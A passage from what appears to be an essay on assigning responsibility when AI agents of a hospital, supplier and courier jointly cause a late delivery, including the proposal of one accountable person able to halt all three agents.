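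Kaiserman doubts that such cases leave no individual responsible, because somebody earlier failed to put proper procedures in place. The same may be true of the late delivery. If the three managers should have realised that small delays could add up, they are responsible for connecting their agents without giving anyone the job of tracking the total delay.

The hospital, the supplier and the courier are harder to treat as one group than a single company is, because they are linked by contracts and may share no directors, budget or way of making decisions. They could create something similar by naming one person to answer for each delivery from order to bedside, with the power to halt all three agents, so that the patient would know whom to ask. But they can arrange this only if they know beforehand which agents will be involved. If the courier's agent finds another agent online to handle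 the last ten miles, perhaps nobody will have agreed to answer for the whole journey.
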